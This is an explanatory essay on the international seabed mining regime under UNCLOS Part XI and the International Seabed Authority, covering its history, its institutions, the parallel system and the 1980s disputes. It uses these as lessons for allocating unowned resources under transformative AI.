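# Lessons from deep-sea mining governance for allocating resources under transformative AI

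## What is the international seabed regime, and why compare it with AI?

The international seabed regime is the set of treaty rules and institutions that governs mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Its core is Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) and a 1994 agreement that changed much of Part XI. Its main institution is the International Seabed Authority (the Authority) in Kingston, Jamaica. The regime interests people who think about advanced AI because its drafters were setting rules for metal-rich rocks on a seabed that nobody owned, and a few industrial countries and their companies looked likely to reach the rocks first. Governments agreed on the rules before anyone had mined the rocks commercially, and so before anyone knew what they were worth. AI could put governments in a similar position over other unowned resources, with less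 time to settle the rules.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It could do this through an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build ever more factories, robots and power plants. A resource grab means taking unowned resources on a large scale before others can take part or agree on rules.

### The nodules and how to lift them

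Most of the commercial interest is in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie on the abyssal plains of the ocean floor, 3,000 to 6,000 metres down. A nodule forms as metal compounds settle in thin layers around a small hard fragment, such as a shark's tooth, and over millions of years it grows to between 2 and 20 centimetres across, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2024), a briefing for US legislators. By weight, a typical nodule is about 27% manganese, 1 to 2% nickel, 0.5 to 1% copper and 0.1 to 0.2% cobalt. Much of the recent interest is due to the use of nickel, cobalt and manganese in electric-car batteries.

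The richest known field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In *Impacts of an industrial deep-sea mining trial on macrofaunal biodiversity*, Stewart, Wiklund and colleagues (2025) estimate that it covers 6 million square kilometres and holds more than 21 billion tonnes of nodules.

The zone holds an estimated 274 million tonnes of nickel, roughly equal to all identified nickel resources on land, according to *Growing nickel supply from the tropics threatens priority conservation areas*. *Low-waste, single-step, sustainable extraction of critical metals from deep-sea polymetallic nodules* makes the deposit look larger by comparing the same figure with 150 million tonnes of reserves on land, and the zone's 44 million tonnes of cobalt with 13 million. Reserves include only what miners can recover at a profit today, while the seabed figures cover all the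 metal thought to be there, profitable or not.

To recover nodules, a ship lowers a remotely operated collector vehicle that drives across the seabed on tracks. The vehicle shoots water at the nodules, which lowers the pressure and sucks them up along with some sediment. A riser pipe several kilometres long then carries them to the ship. The crew separates out the nodules and, as Monash Lens' *The technology behind deep-sea mining* describes, pumps the leftover water and sediment back into the ocean. The nodules go ashore for processing.

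*Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track* (Jones, Arias and colleagues, 2025) traces the design to a 1979 test in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The Ocean Minerals Company drove a vehicle about ten metres wide over the seabed, connected to a ship by a riser pipe. When the researchers visited the site in 2023, the tracks looked much as they had 44 years earlier. Some animals had returned, but large animals that live fixed to one spot were still scarce where the vehicle had passed.

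The largest trial so far took place in October 2022. Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, and the offshore contractor Allseas drove a prototype mining machine over more than 80 kilometres of seabed at a depth of 4,280 metres and brought up over 3,000 tonnes of nodules. Two months later, Stewart and colleagues found 37% fewer small sediment-dwelling animals in the tracks than just before the test. The trial stayed within an area of two kilometres by four, whereas a single commercial operation would mine about 400 square kilometres a year, according to the estimate Jones and colleagues use. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the machinery works than that anyone can run it at commercial scale.

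Miners are also exploring two other kinds of deposit. Polymetallic sulphides build up around hot springs on the seabed and contain copper, zinc, gold and silver. Cobalt-rich crusts coat the sides of undersea mountains. Mining either would require machines that cut or scrape rock. Both have drawn fewer companies than the nodules.

### The Area and the common heritage of mankind

UNCLOS calls the international seabed "the Area" and defines it as the seabed, ocean floor and subsoil beyond the limits of any state's jurisdiction. A coastal state has rights over the seabed out to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and further if it can show that its continental shelf extends beyond that.

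The exact edge of the international seabed is unsettled. By March 2026, only 20 members of the International Seabed Authority had deposited the charts or coordinates that show where their continental shelf ends, according to its annual report (International Seabed Authority, 2026). *Governance Challenges of Deep Seabed Mining* (Pecoraro and Shah, 2026) notes that more than fifty applications for an extended shelf still await a decision, and that the uncertainty has not deterred anyone from exploring.

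The regime is also narrower than its name suggests. It covers only minerals, whether solid, liquid or gas, and does not change the legal status of the water above. Shipping and fishing above the Area follow the ordinary law of the high seas.

Article 136 of UNCLOS reads in full: "The Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind." The phrase "common heritage of mankind" comes from a 1970 UN General Assembly declaration, which followed a 1967 speech by Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo. The phrase settles very little by itself. Its practical meaning comes from the surrounding articles, which the International Seabed Authority's *Unofficial Consolidation of Part XI of the United Nations Convention* (2025) prints alongside the 1994 changes. Lawyers usually divide that meaning into five elements.

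The ban on appropriation is the element with the most legal force. Under Article 137, no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and no state, company or individual may appropriate any part of it. The article also forbids recognition of such claims, which matters because a claim to territory is worth little if no other government accepts it.

Common management follows from the same article. All rights in the minerals belong to "mankind as a whole", and the Authority acts on its behalf. Under Article 140, mining must benefit everyone, with particular regard for developing states, and the Authority must share the financial proceeds equitably. No formula for doing so exists yet. Pecoraro and Shah write that members have not decided whether to pay governments directly or put the money into a global fund. Article 141 covers the fourth element, peaceful use.

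Care for later generations has the weakest support in the text, since none of these articles mentions them. The nearest binding duty is in Article 145, which requires the Authority to adopt rules to protect the marine environment from the effects of mining. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, writes in her foreword to the consolidated text that the seabed belongs to no one nation or generation. This is a fair statement of the ideal, but the foreword is not legally binding.

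The common heritage principle differs from two older ideas. In Roman law, a thing without an owner (*res nullius*) belonged to whoever took it first. Under that rule, a country could occupy a nodule field and own all of it, including the seabed itself. Under the second idea, freedom of the high seas, no country can own any part of the open ocean, but every country's ships may use it, and a crew keeps the fish it catches. If mining worked the same way, a company would own the nodules it lifted but not the seabed, and it could start without permission from any international body.

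The common heritage principle rules out the first-taker rule by banning territorial claims. It also rules out the fishing analogy, because under a separate paragraph of Article 137 nobody may acquire rights in minerals, even those already brought up, except under Part XI. In practice, the dispute has been over this second prohibition. The International Seabed Authority's *Introduction to Part XI of UNCLOS and the 1994 Agreement* recounts that the few industrial states that resisted the new principle regarded seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. The Metals Company now describes it the same way. It has turned to the United States, which never joined UNCLOS and is moving to license mining under its own law.

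### Who runs it, and who holds the contracts

Every party to UNCLOS is automatically a member of the Authority. At the end of March 2026, the Authority had 172 members (171 states and the European Union). Kyrgyzstan and Cambodia were the latest to join.

All of them sit in the Assembly, the supreme political body, which approves the budget and gives final approval to regulations. Much of the real decision-making happens in the Council, which has 36 seats. The distribution of those seats, which the International Seabed Authority sets out in its list of organs, gives weight to economic interests as well as to numbers:

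| Council group | Seats |
|---|---|
| Major consumers of the metals | 4 |
| Major investors in seabed mining | 4 |
| Major exporters of the metals | 4 |
| Developing states and special interests | 6 |
| Balance between the world's regions | 18 |

The Council elects the Legal and Technical Commission, currently 41 specialists in fields such as geology, oceanography, environmental protection and law. It reviews applications, checks contractors' annual reports, drafts regulations and advises the Council on all three. The International Seabed Authority's *The Legal and Technical Commission* lists three sets of exploration regulations, one for each type of deposit, among the Commission's achievements.

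The Secretariat does the Authority's daily work. It is small for its job, with 57 established posts, and the whole Authority has a two-year budget of about $26.4 million. UNCLOS also provides for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run on behalf of all states. So far the Enterprise has an interim director general and some draft business models, but it does not operate independently of the Secretariat.

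The Authority's rules distinguish exploration from exploitation. Exploration covers searching for deposits, surveying the seabed and its wildlife, and testing equipment. Exploitation is commercial mining. An exploration contract runs for 15 years, and the Council can extend it by five years at a time. The Authority finished its exploration regulations for all three types of deposit years ago. Its exploitation regulations are still a draft, and in March 2026 the Council asked for another revision.

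Exploration can therefore last for decades. Interoceanmetal, a joint organisation sponsored by six states, including Poland, Cuba and Russia, began its contract in March 2001. The Council extended it in 2016, 2021 and March 2026. When the latest extension runs out, Interoceanmetal will have been exploring the same zone for thirty years.

Contract holders are called contractors. Some are governments, such as those of India and South Korea, which deal with the Authority directly. A company needs a sponsoring state, meaning a party to UNCLOS that vouches for the company and must supervise it. The Legal and Technical Commission then reviews the application, and the Council decides whether to approve it.

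Sponsoring a company exposes a state to limited legal risk. Under Article 139, it is liable for damage caused by its own failure to supervise the company, but not for the company's breach if the state took "all necessary and appropriate measures" to make the company comply. A sponsor must therefore have proper laws and enforce them.

The sponsor also does not have to be the country where the money comes from. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources, which a Canadian firm owns. A contractor's owner can also change while its contracts stay in force. After Loke Marine Minerals, the parent company of UK Seabed Resources, went bankrupt, Glomar Minerals took over UK Seabed Resources along with its rights and duties, and in November 2025 the British government confirmed that it would remain the sponsor. This is a weakness in a regime that depends on states to control companies, because the government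 with the legal duty may have little power over the people making the decisions.

As of March 2026, the Authority had 31 exploration contracts in force: 19 for nodules, 8 for sulphides and 4 for crusts. The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 17 of them in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. It names 21 contractors, several of which hold more than one contract. Pecoraro and Shah give 22, which does not match the names on the list. The contracts cover about 1.5 million square kilometres, close to the area of Mongolia. Chinese organisations hold five contracts, more than those of any other country.

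All 31 are for exploration only. By October 2026 no company had applied to the Authority for permission to exploit, and commercial seabed mining had not begun anywhere, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size*.

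## How did the seabed become common heritage, and what was left out?

In a speech to the UN General Assembly's political committee that began on 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo said that the deep seabed held immense mineral wealth, that the technology to reach it would soon exist, and that a few advanced countries could take all of it. *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction* (Egede and Charles, 2021) traces his legal concern to a 1958 treaty on the continental shelf, the shallow seabed along a coast. The treaty gave a coastal state rights over the seabed down to 200 metres, and beyond that wherever the depth of the water allowed exploitation. Read literally, this meant the limit would move outwards as drilling improved, until coastal states had divided up the whole ocean floor. Pardo predicted a scramble larger than the colonial one in Asia and Africa.

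Pardo asked the Assembly to declare the seabed beyond national jurisdiction a common heritage of mankind and to begin work on a treaty that would create a special agency to hold it as trustee for all countries. He did not want the General Assembly itself to be the trustee. Small countries had the same vote there as the United States or the Soviet Union, and he thought that no country able to mine would accept a trustee with equal voting. Governments were still arguing about votes 15 years later.

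The idea was older than Pardo's speech. Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne (2002), in *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining*, an insiders' history that the Authority published, find versions of it in nineteenth-century legal writing and at a UN conference in 1958. In July 1966, US President Lyndon Johnson warned against "a race to grab and to hold the lands under the high seas". Pardo put the idea on the Assembly's agenda. According to Ranganathan, in *Ocean Floor Grab*, he left out the water above the seabed because he expected the major powers to resist anything that affected the freedom of the seas. His proposal therefore did not cover fish and other marine life.

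### The moratorium and the Declaration

The powerful states agreed on little in the early votes. In 1968, the Soviet bloc voted in committee against even asking the UN Secretary-General to study an international seabed body. Its delegate said such a body would serve "international imperialist monopolies". The United States, Britain and several other Western countries abstained. Britain's delegate said most governments had not yet decided what kind of regime they wanted.

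On 15 December 1969, the Assembly passed the moratorium resolution by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. It declared that states and companies must leave the resources of the deep seabed alone until an international regime existed, and that no claim would be recognized in the meantime. Most industrial states opposed it. The United States argued that it was not legally binding, as is true of nearly all General Assembly resolutions. Many countries could not mine and so lost nothing from a pause, but the few that might soon be able to had refused to accept one.

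The Declaration of Principles won much wider support. An Assembly committee had failed to agree on a text, so its chairman, Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, put one together through private consultations. On 17 December 1970, the Assembly adopted it by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, including those of the Soviet Union and its allies. The Declaration contained most of the principles that later went into Part XI and promised a treaty that would share the benefits equitably.

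The drafters got this near-unanimity by leaving two large questions open. One was whether anyone could mine before the treaty existed. Developing countries read the Declaration as a ban, while the United States still treated mining as a lawful use of the high seas. The other was where the Area began, since states had not agreed how far national jurisdiction extended.

### What coastal states kept for themselves

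Coastal states had been extending their claims since 1945, when US President Harry Truman announced that the resources of the American continental shelf belonged to the United States. No government objected, and several Latin American states then claimed the seabed and the water out to 200 nautical miles.

The best chance to include something valuable in the common heritage came in 1970, when President Richard Nixon proposed that every country give up its claims to seabed resources beyond a depth of 200 metres. From there to the edge of the continental margin, the coastal state would manage extraction as a trustee and pass part of the revenue to an international authority to help developing countries. Beyond the margin, the authority would manage the seabed directly. Ranganathan points out that some oil and gas would have fallen inside the shared zone. American oil companies considered the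 plan a massive giveaway, but the US military liked it because narrow national zones would let submarines operate close to foreign coasts.

Developing countries rejected the proposal. They associated the word "trusteeship" with colonialism, suspected an attempt to sidestep the common heritage principle, and noticed that the United States, with its wide and shallow eastern shelf, would benefit from a depth limit. They were right about the benefit to the United States, but some developing countries would have gained too, and landlocked ones had the most to lose from the alternative of wide national zones. After this reception and pressure from the oil industry, the United States came to support such zones.

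The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea opened in 1973. It assigned the limits of national jurisdiction to one committee and the common heritage regime to another, so the delegates designing the regime had no control over how much seabed it would cover. Tommy Koh of Singapore, the conference's last president, recalls in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* that some coastal states claimed 200 miles of territorial sea and others only a 200-mile economic zone. The conference adopted the economic zone, in which a coastal state controls the fish and minerals but foreign ships keep their freedom to pass. Where the continental margin extends beyond 200 miles, the state's seabed rights extend with it, up to 350 miles from the coast or 100 miles beyond the point where the water reaches 2,500 metres.

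These rules put between 36% and 40% of the ocean under national control, depending on the estimate. Oil occurs in the crust of continents and their margins, not in deep-ocean crust, so coastal states got nearly all of it, along with most of the fish. The shared part still covered roughly half of the Earth's surface, according to *On the Cultural Stakes of Deep Seabed Mining*, but it contained mainly metal under several kilometres of water.

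Article 82 of UNCLOS is the small remnant of Nixon's idea. It applies only to the part of a continental shelf beyond 200 miles. A coastal state pays nothing on a site's first five years of production. In the sixth year it pays 1% of the value or volume produced, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year to 7% in the twelfth year, where it stays. Over 20 years of level output, this comes to 4.2% of the total. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral pays nothing. The Authority distributes the money among parties to the treaty, with particular regard for the poorest and the landlocked.

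Ranganathan calls the whole development a grab, and she blames the law as well as governments. No company will invest heavily in a fixed seabed site without an exclusive right to mine it, and nobody could grant that right under the old freedom of the seas. The new law gave coastal states and the Authority the power to grant it. This made large-scale extraction possible, along with the losses it may bring to fishing communities, miners on land and marine life. The law also presented political choices as geographical facts. Governments justified their claims by calling the shelf a natural prolongation of the land, yet the legal shelves of 34 countries include some deep ocean floor.

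In 1950 the lawyer Humphrey Waldock, later a judge at the World Court, wrote that there were economic arguments for regulating offshore oil internationally, because many countries had no oil, but he set the idea aside as unfeasible.

There is a good case for coastal zones, much of which Ranganathan reports. A nearby government is best placed to supervise drilling and has obvious security reasons to want to. More important, governments chose to make coastal rights automatic, so a poor coastal country owns the oil off its shore even if it takes fifty years to find the money to extract it. The rival legal theory would have based rights on effective occupation, which favours whoever arrives first with the equipment. The zones took resources from landlocked countries, but they also stopped technologically advanced countries from taking them. "Grab" describes only the first of these effects well.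 It is also a strong word for the Area, where nobody has yet mined commercially.

### Who wanted what from the rest

Industrial countries wanted a secure supply of metal. The United States imported 71% of its primary nickel in 1975, according to *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) brief (Doelling, 1978). These governments favoured an international body that would do little more than license companies, with voting rules that gave them an effective veto.

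The Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, wanted the Authority to do all the mining itself, through the Enterprise, on terms that members would set by one vote per country. Its concerns extended beyond metal to the New International Economic Order, a programme to shift wealth, technology and decision-making power towards poorer countries, which the General Assembly had called for in a 1974 declaration. The seabed was the first place where a treaty might put that programme into practice. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on the seabed, said that he had drawn on the declaration in preparing a negotiating text. American officials worried about the same connection, because a concession on seabed technology could become a precedent elsewhere.

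Countries that mined nickel, copper, cobalt or manganese on land feared cheap competition and wanted limits on seabed production. Rich countries such as Canada and Australia were on the same side as developing exporters. The limits would protect exporters at the expense of everyone who buys metal, including most developing countries.

Landlocked countries had an interest in keeping national zones narrow, because every mile coastal states gained shrank the Area. But they had little to bargain with, and solidarity within the Group of 77 also worked against them. Ranganathan reports that Tanzania, Sri Lanka and India all came to support the 200-mile limit that Latin American states favoured, even though it went against India's own interest. Landlocked countries received a favourable mention in the rules on benefit sharing and a qualified right to some of the surplus fish in their neighbours'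 zones.

### The parallel system

By 1976, the negotiators were deadlocked over whether companies would have any right to mine. In April, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said the United States could accept an Enterprise if companies kept their own access. Each company would propose two mine sites, and the Authority would keep one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The Group of 77 replied that the Enterprise would be worthless without money or machines. In September, Kissinger added a promise to help finance the Enterprise and transfer technology to it, and suggested a later conference to review the arrangement.

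This became the parallel system, in which the Enterprise would mine alongside outside contractors. The delegates spent six more years on the details. The 1994 Agreement removed or rewrote many of them, but the 1982 version shows what developing countries asked for in exchange for letting companies mine.

The Enterprise was to start with enough money to develop one complete mine, including transport, processing and marketing. The MIT brief estimated that a mining company would have to spend about $560 million before its first sale. Parties to the treaty would supply half of the Enterprise's starting money as interest-free loans and guarantee commercial borrowing for the other half, each in proportion to its share of the UN budget. The Enterprise could also go without paying the Authority for up to ten years after it began production.

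### One application from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to open a mine of the size the MIT researchers treated as typical. Each year it would lift about 2.7 million tonnes of nodules and sell about 38,800 tonnes of nickel, plus copper and cobalt, for a total of $258 million. Under the 1982 rules, its application would go as follows.

1. **Sponsorship and fee.** The company finds a sponsoring state, shows that it has the money and technical ability, and pays $500,000 for the Authority to process the application.

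2. **Two sites.** It submits an area large enough for two mines, divided into two parts of equal estimated commercial value, and hands over its survey data for both. The Authority has 45 days to choose the part it wants, or 90 if it asks an expert to check that the data are complete. That part becomes the reserved area once the company has its contract for the other. Lawyers call this site banking.

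3. **Contract.** The company submits a plan of work for its own half. Once the Authority approves the plan, the company has an exclusive right to that site and owes $1 million a year.

4. **Production authorisation.** Before it can mine commercially, the company needs a share of a worldwide production ceiling. If too many companies apply, the Authority selects among them.

5. **Technology.** If the Enterprise cannot buy suitable equipment and know-how on the open market on fair terms, the company must sell it what it uses itself, at a commercial price. A developing country that takes up the reserved area can make the same demand. The duty lasts until ten years after the Enterprise starts commercial production.

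6. **Payments.** When production begins, the company chooses between two schemes. It can pay a flat charge of 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that, which for this mine means about $13 million and then $31 million a year. Or it can pay a lower charge of 2%, later 4%, plus a share of its profits from mining. That share starts at 35% and reaches 70% on the most profitable part once the company has recovered its costs.

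The two-site rule works like letting one child cut the cake and the other choose. A company that does not know which half it will lose has good reason to make them equal. The rule's weakness is that the Authority has to rely on the company's data when it chooses, so a company that knew one half was better and could hide this might still keep it. Even so, the rule gave the Enterprise a surveyed site at the company's expense.

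The production ceiling was the most intricate provision. It tied seabed output to growth in the world's nickel consumption, measured along a trend line to smooth out good and bad years. For an interim period of up to 25 years, contractors together could supply five years' growth from before the first mine opened, plus 60% of the growth after that:

ceiling = [N(s − 1) − N(s − 6)] + 0.6 × [N(y) − N(s − 1)]

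Here N is trend consumption of nickel, s is the year the first mine opens, and y is the year for which a company wants authorisation. If consumption starts at 700,000 tonnes and grows by 3% a year, the ceiling in the opening year is about 126,000 tonnes. The rules reserve 38,000 tonnes of that for the Enterprise, almost exactly the output of one MIT-sized mine. The remainder is enough for two mines like our company's in the opening year and three by the fifth year.

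Fifteen years after the first commercial production, a review conference would examine whether the arrangement had worked. If members could not agree on changes within five years, three-quarters of them could adopt amendments. Once three-quarters had ratified the amendments, they would bind every party, including those that had voted no, but would not affect existing contracts. One of the United States' strongest objections to the text was that it could face treaty obligations it had never accepted.

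Resolution II, which the conference attached to its final documents, gave separate protection to companies that had already spent money on exploration. To qualify as a pioneer investor, an applicant generally had to have spent at least $30 million before 1983. It could then register an exploration area of up to 150,000 square kilometres before the treaty took effect, and would later have priority for production over everyone except the Enterprise. The resolution named France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union as eligible, along with four multinational consortia. Pioneers also had to offer two sites.

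### How a computer model helped settle the payments

The payment terms were hard to negotiate because nobody had ever run a seabed mine. Companies had an incentive to understate how much they expected to earn, and developing countries could not check their figures. Koh, who chaired the group on finance from 1978, needed figures that both sides would believe.

A team led by J. D. Nyhart at MIT had built a financial model of a complete mining venture. The user enters almost 200 assumptions, from the depth of the site to metal prices and tax rules. The program works out the pumps, pipes and ships that the venture needs, adds up the costs and calculates the cash flow for each year. From this it derives the internal rate of return, which is the discount rate r that makes the project's net present value zero:

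Σ CFₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ = 0

where CFₜ is the cash flow in year t. A company invests only if r is comfortably higher than what it could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Doelling's brief gives the results for the standard case and for several changes to it:

| Assumption | Rate of return |
|---|---|
| Standard case | 18.14% |
| Revenue 25% higher | 24.45% |
| Revenue 25% lower | 9.51% |
| Capital costs 25% higher | 15.01% |
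| Operating costs 25% higher | 15.07% |
| Two-year delay between investment and production | 12.95% |

The figures show that timing matters as well as the total, because money that a company pays years before its first sale hurts it far more than the same sum paid out of later profits. *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation handbook, describes how the MIT model changed delegates' minds on this point. India, speaking for developing countries, had asked for an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States had refused any initial fee. The model persuaded the Indian delegates that such a large early payment was nearly unworkable, and the Americans that companies could afford some initial fee. By Doelling's figures, the $60 million fee would have added more than a tenth to what a company had to spend before earning anything.

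The final terms also made use of the disagreement about how profitable mining would be. A flat charge is due even in bad years. If our company's revenue fell by a quarter, it would still owe almost $10 million a year at 5%, although its rate of return had nearly halved. A profit share rises and falls with profits. Companies that feared low metal prices could therefore accept a high top rate of profit share in exchange for a low fixed charge, and developing countries that expected large profits could accept the same deal. Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, describes how models can help negotiators find deals that use their differences in this way, and can let them leave an entrenched position without seeming to give in. His later book on the seabed's financial terms, which Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) summarise, considers how the sides differed in the odds they gave an outcome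 and in their aversion to risk.

Delegates had some reason to trust the model. Nyhart's team had developed more than 75% of its cost estimates independently of the four industry consortia, although company representatives had reviewed drafts. The assumptions were open, and anyone could change them. But the model could still be wrong, because it took metal prices as an input without estimating how likely those prices were. It projected a healthy return, yet the industry still does not exist. The model did give delegates a common basis for argument, which was enough to settle this part of the treaty. The approach is still in use. International Seabed Authority (2019), a briefing note on payment options, again relies on an MIT model and treats a return of 17 to 18% as the threshold for commercial viability.

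It was much less useful for assessing political risk, which entered the calculations only as delay. *Investments in Deep Sea Mining*, an assessment from the investors' side during the talks, judged the technology feasible and the metal markets likely to improve, but called the political future "dismal". Sebenius describes a similar limit from the negotiators' side, arguing that the kind of reasoning models offer may be irrelevant where basic values clash. Calculating a rate of return could not settle whether companies should have to sell their technology, or how many votes the United States should have.

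### The vote of April 1982

In the summer of 1980, the negotiations seemed nearly finished. Engo reported a breakthrough on the seabed package, and the conference issued a draft convention. Meanwhile, the United States had passed the 1980 US Act, which let it license its own companies. Nandan and colleagues write that this and similar laws elsewhere made the Group of 77 less willing to make further concessions.

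Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, and his administration withdrew from the bargaining to review the entire text. It objected to most of what Kissinger had offered in 1976 and much else: the financing of the Enterprise, compulsory technology transfer, production limits, the review conference and the lack of a guaranteed American seat on the Authority's Council. It was not bound by what earlier American negotiators had accepted, and it objected even to revenue sharing, which the MIT model had helped to settle.

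The Americans returned in 1982 with 68 pages of amendments, known as the Green Book. The Group of 77 considered them for two days and rejected them as a basis for talks. Eleven mostly Western countries, including Canada, Australia and the Nordic states, then drafted a compromise that would have given Reagan most of what he wanted. The head of the US delegation, James Malone, refused to consider it. Some participants believed a deal had been within reach, but that the Green Book spoiled it by looking like an attempt to stall. This is plausible, but the Group of 77 had not accepted the compromise either.

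On 30 April 1982, the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting against it, but their reasons had little to do with mining. Turkey and Venezuela objected to provisions on maritime boundaries, and Israel to the status the conference had given the Palestine Liberation Organization.

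The abstentions mattered more. The Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982), a critical report from a conservative American think tank, counts most of industrial Western Europe and the Eastern bloc among them, while France, Canada and Japan voted yes. The Eastern bloc was unhappy that resolution II recognised more pioneer sites for Western countries, and most of its members signed later. West Germany and Britain stayed out because of the mining rules. Most governments supported the new system, but it lacked the support of several that were supposed to lend the Enterprise money and whose companies owned the technology it would need to buy.

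## Why was the treaty rewritten in 1994, and what was given up?

On 9 July 1982, ten weeks after the vote, President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign UNCLOS. He objected to the mining rules, and his administration called most of the rest of the treaty acceptable. In January he had set six conditions for those rules and promised to support ratification if the negotiators met them. Malone, his chief negotiator, told Congress that the Senate would approve a treaty that met the conditions.

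*The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman 1994) quotes these statements and matches each objection with the later change that answered it. Bernard Oxman, deputy head of the US delegation in 1981, wanted the United States to join, so he had reason to present the objections as settled. His quotations are still a convenient record of what the administration wanted.

Part of the case was economic. Malone said the administration had a "consumer-oriented philosophy" and that the treaty had a "protectionist bias". A production ceiling would limit seabed mining to protect producers on land. It would also force the Authority to choose among applicants, so a qualified American company might get no contract. The Enterprise would have cheap finance and a right to buy other firms' technology. Malone feared that private companies could not compete and would have to enter joint ventures with the Enterprise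 or with developing countries, and that the Enterprise might gain a monopoly. The treaty did give the Enterprise these advantages, but the fear of a monopoly looks exaggerated because the Enterprise had no staff, ships or money.

The administration also objected to who would make the decisions. The Assembly, where each country had one vote, would set general policy, and the United States had no guaranteed seat on the Council. Malone thought countries with major economic interests should be able to prevent decisions that harmed them. The review conference raised a constitutional problem, because its amendments could bind the United States without the Senate's consent. The Authority could also share surplus revenue with national liberation movements, such as the Palestine Liberation Organization.

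Better prices would not have settled all of Reagan's objections. One of his six conditions was that the mining rules set no "undesirable precedents for international organizations", and another ruled out any compulsory transfer of private technology. Companies would have received a commercial price for their technology under the 1982 text, but the administration objected to forcing them to transfer it.

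Most other industrial countries signed UNCLOS but held off on ratifying it. Sweden, which had helped draft the failed compromise of 1982, later described Part XI as too cumbersome and too expensive for what mining was likely to earn.

### A rival system of licences

The United States already had an alternative. The *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* (1980), or the 1980 US Act, treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, which any country may exercise with reasonable regard for others. Congress noted that the United States had voted for the 1970 Declaration, and it left the common heritage principle for a future treaty to define rather than rejecting it. The act was a stopgap until such a treaty took effect for the United States, and Congress urged the Secretary of State to negotiate one. The act has lasted, and Congress was still amending it in November 2002.

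The act controls people and ships, not territory. No American citizen or company may explore or mine the deep seabed without authorisation. In section 3, the United States does not "assert sovereignty or sovereign or exclusive rights or jurisdiction" over any part of the seabed, or claim ownership of the minerals.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal ocean and weather agency, issues licences for exploration and permits for commercial recovery. Whoever files first has priority. The applicant chooses the site, though a permit may not cover more seabed than the company needs for its first 20 years of production. A licence holder that still meets the requirements has a right to a permit. NOAA must first find that the work will not:

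- interfere unreasonably with other countries' freedoms on the high seas
- conflict with a treaty that binds the United States
- create a situation likely to lead to armed conflict
- cause significant environmental harm
- endanger life and property at sea to an inordinate degree.

The company must mine from American-registered ships and normally process the nodules in the United States. As passed, the act covered only nodules, and no permit could allow commercial mining before 1988.

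It also imposed a small tax, which Congress intended for a fund to share with other countries under a future treaty. The tax was 3.75% of an "imputed value" set at a fifth of the metals' market value, which works out to 0.75% of market value. The MIT-sized mine in the earlier example, with metal sales of $258 million a year, would owe about $1.9 million a year. Under the 1982 rules, the flat charge alone would have been about $13 million in each of the first ten years.

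A mining company needs a site that nobody else can mine, but the United States claims no sovereignty over the seabed, so it cannot exclude everyone else from one. An American licence excludes only other Americans and the nationals of "reciprocating states", countries with compatible laws that agree to respect American licences. A Soviet ship could have mined the same nodules without breaking American law. If anyone outside these groups interferes with a licensed miner, the Secretary of State must try to resolve the dispute through negotiation, conciliation, arbitration or a tribunal.

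Nandan and colleagues list similar laws passed by West Germany in 1980, Britain and France in 1981, Japan in 1982 and Italy in 1985. All five governments described their laws as interim, disclaimed sovereignty and said they still wanted a treaty based on common heritage. None of the laws required a second site for the Enterprise, limited production or forced companies to sell technology.

In September 1982, the United States, Britain, France and West Germany agreed on interim arrangements for nodule sites. Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands joined them in a wider understanding in August 1984. The agreements gave governments a way to resolve overlapping claims, and each government promised not to license a site that another had already authorised. France and Japan kept their options open by also registering as pioneer investors under UNCLOS.

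The Group of 77, the Soviet Union and China said that national laws of this kind could not create any rights. The dispute peaked in 1985, after American consortia had received exploration licences for areas that pioneer investors also claimed. On 30 August the Preparatory Commission, which was drafting the Authority's first rules, declared any claim outside the UNCLOS system "wholly illegal". Nobody mined commercially under either system, so no government had to decide how to respond to a rival's ship on its site.

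### Why both sides returned to talks

Developing countries were about to get a treaty without the members who were supposed to pay for it. By 1989, UNCLOS had 42 of the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force. All but one of the 42 states, Iceland, were developing countries, and together the 42 paid 4% of the UN budget, according to Nandan and colleagues. The 1982 text divided the Enterprise's starting money in proportion to UN budget shares. The MIT brief estimated that a mine needed $560 million before its first sale. If these countries had supplied only their own shares of that amount, the Enterprise would have had about $22 million in loans and guarantees.

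The expected wealth also seemed further off. Metal prices had not risen as investors in the 1970s had hoped, private investment in seabed mining had almost stopped, and governments had cut back their own research. The Preparatory Commission had already planned for a smaller Secretariat and agreed that the Enterprise should not mine until mining was commercially viable. Concessions on production limits and technology were easier to make because nobody expected to produce anything for decades.

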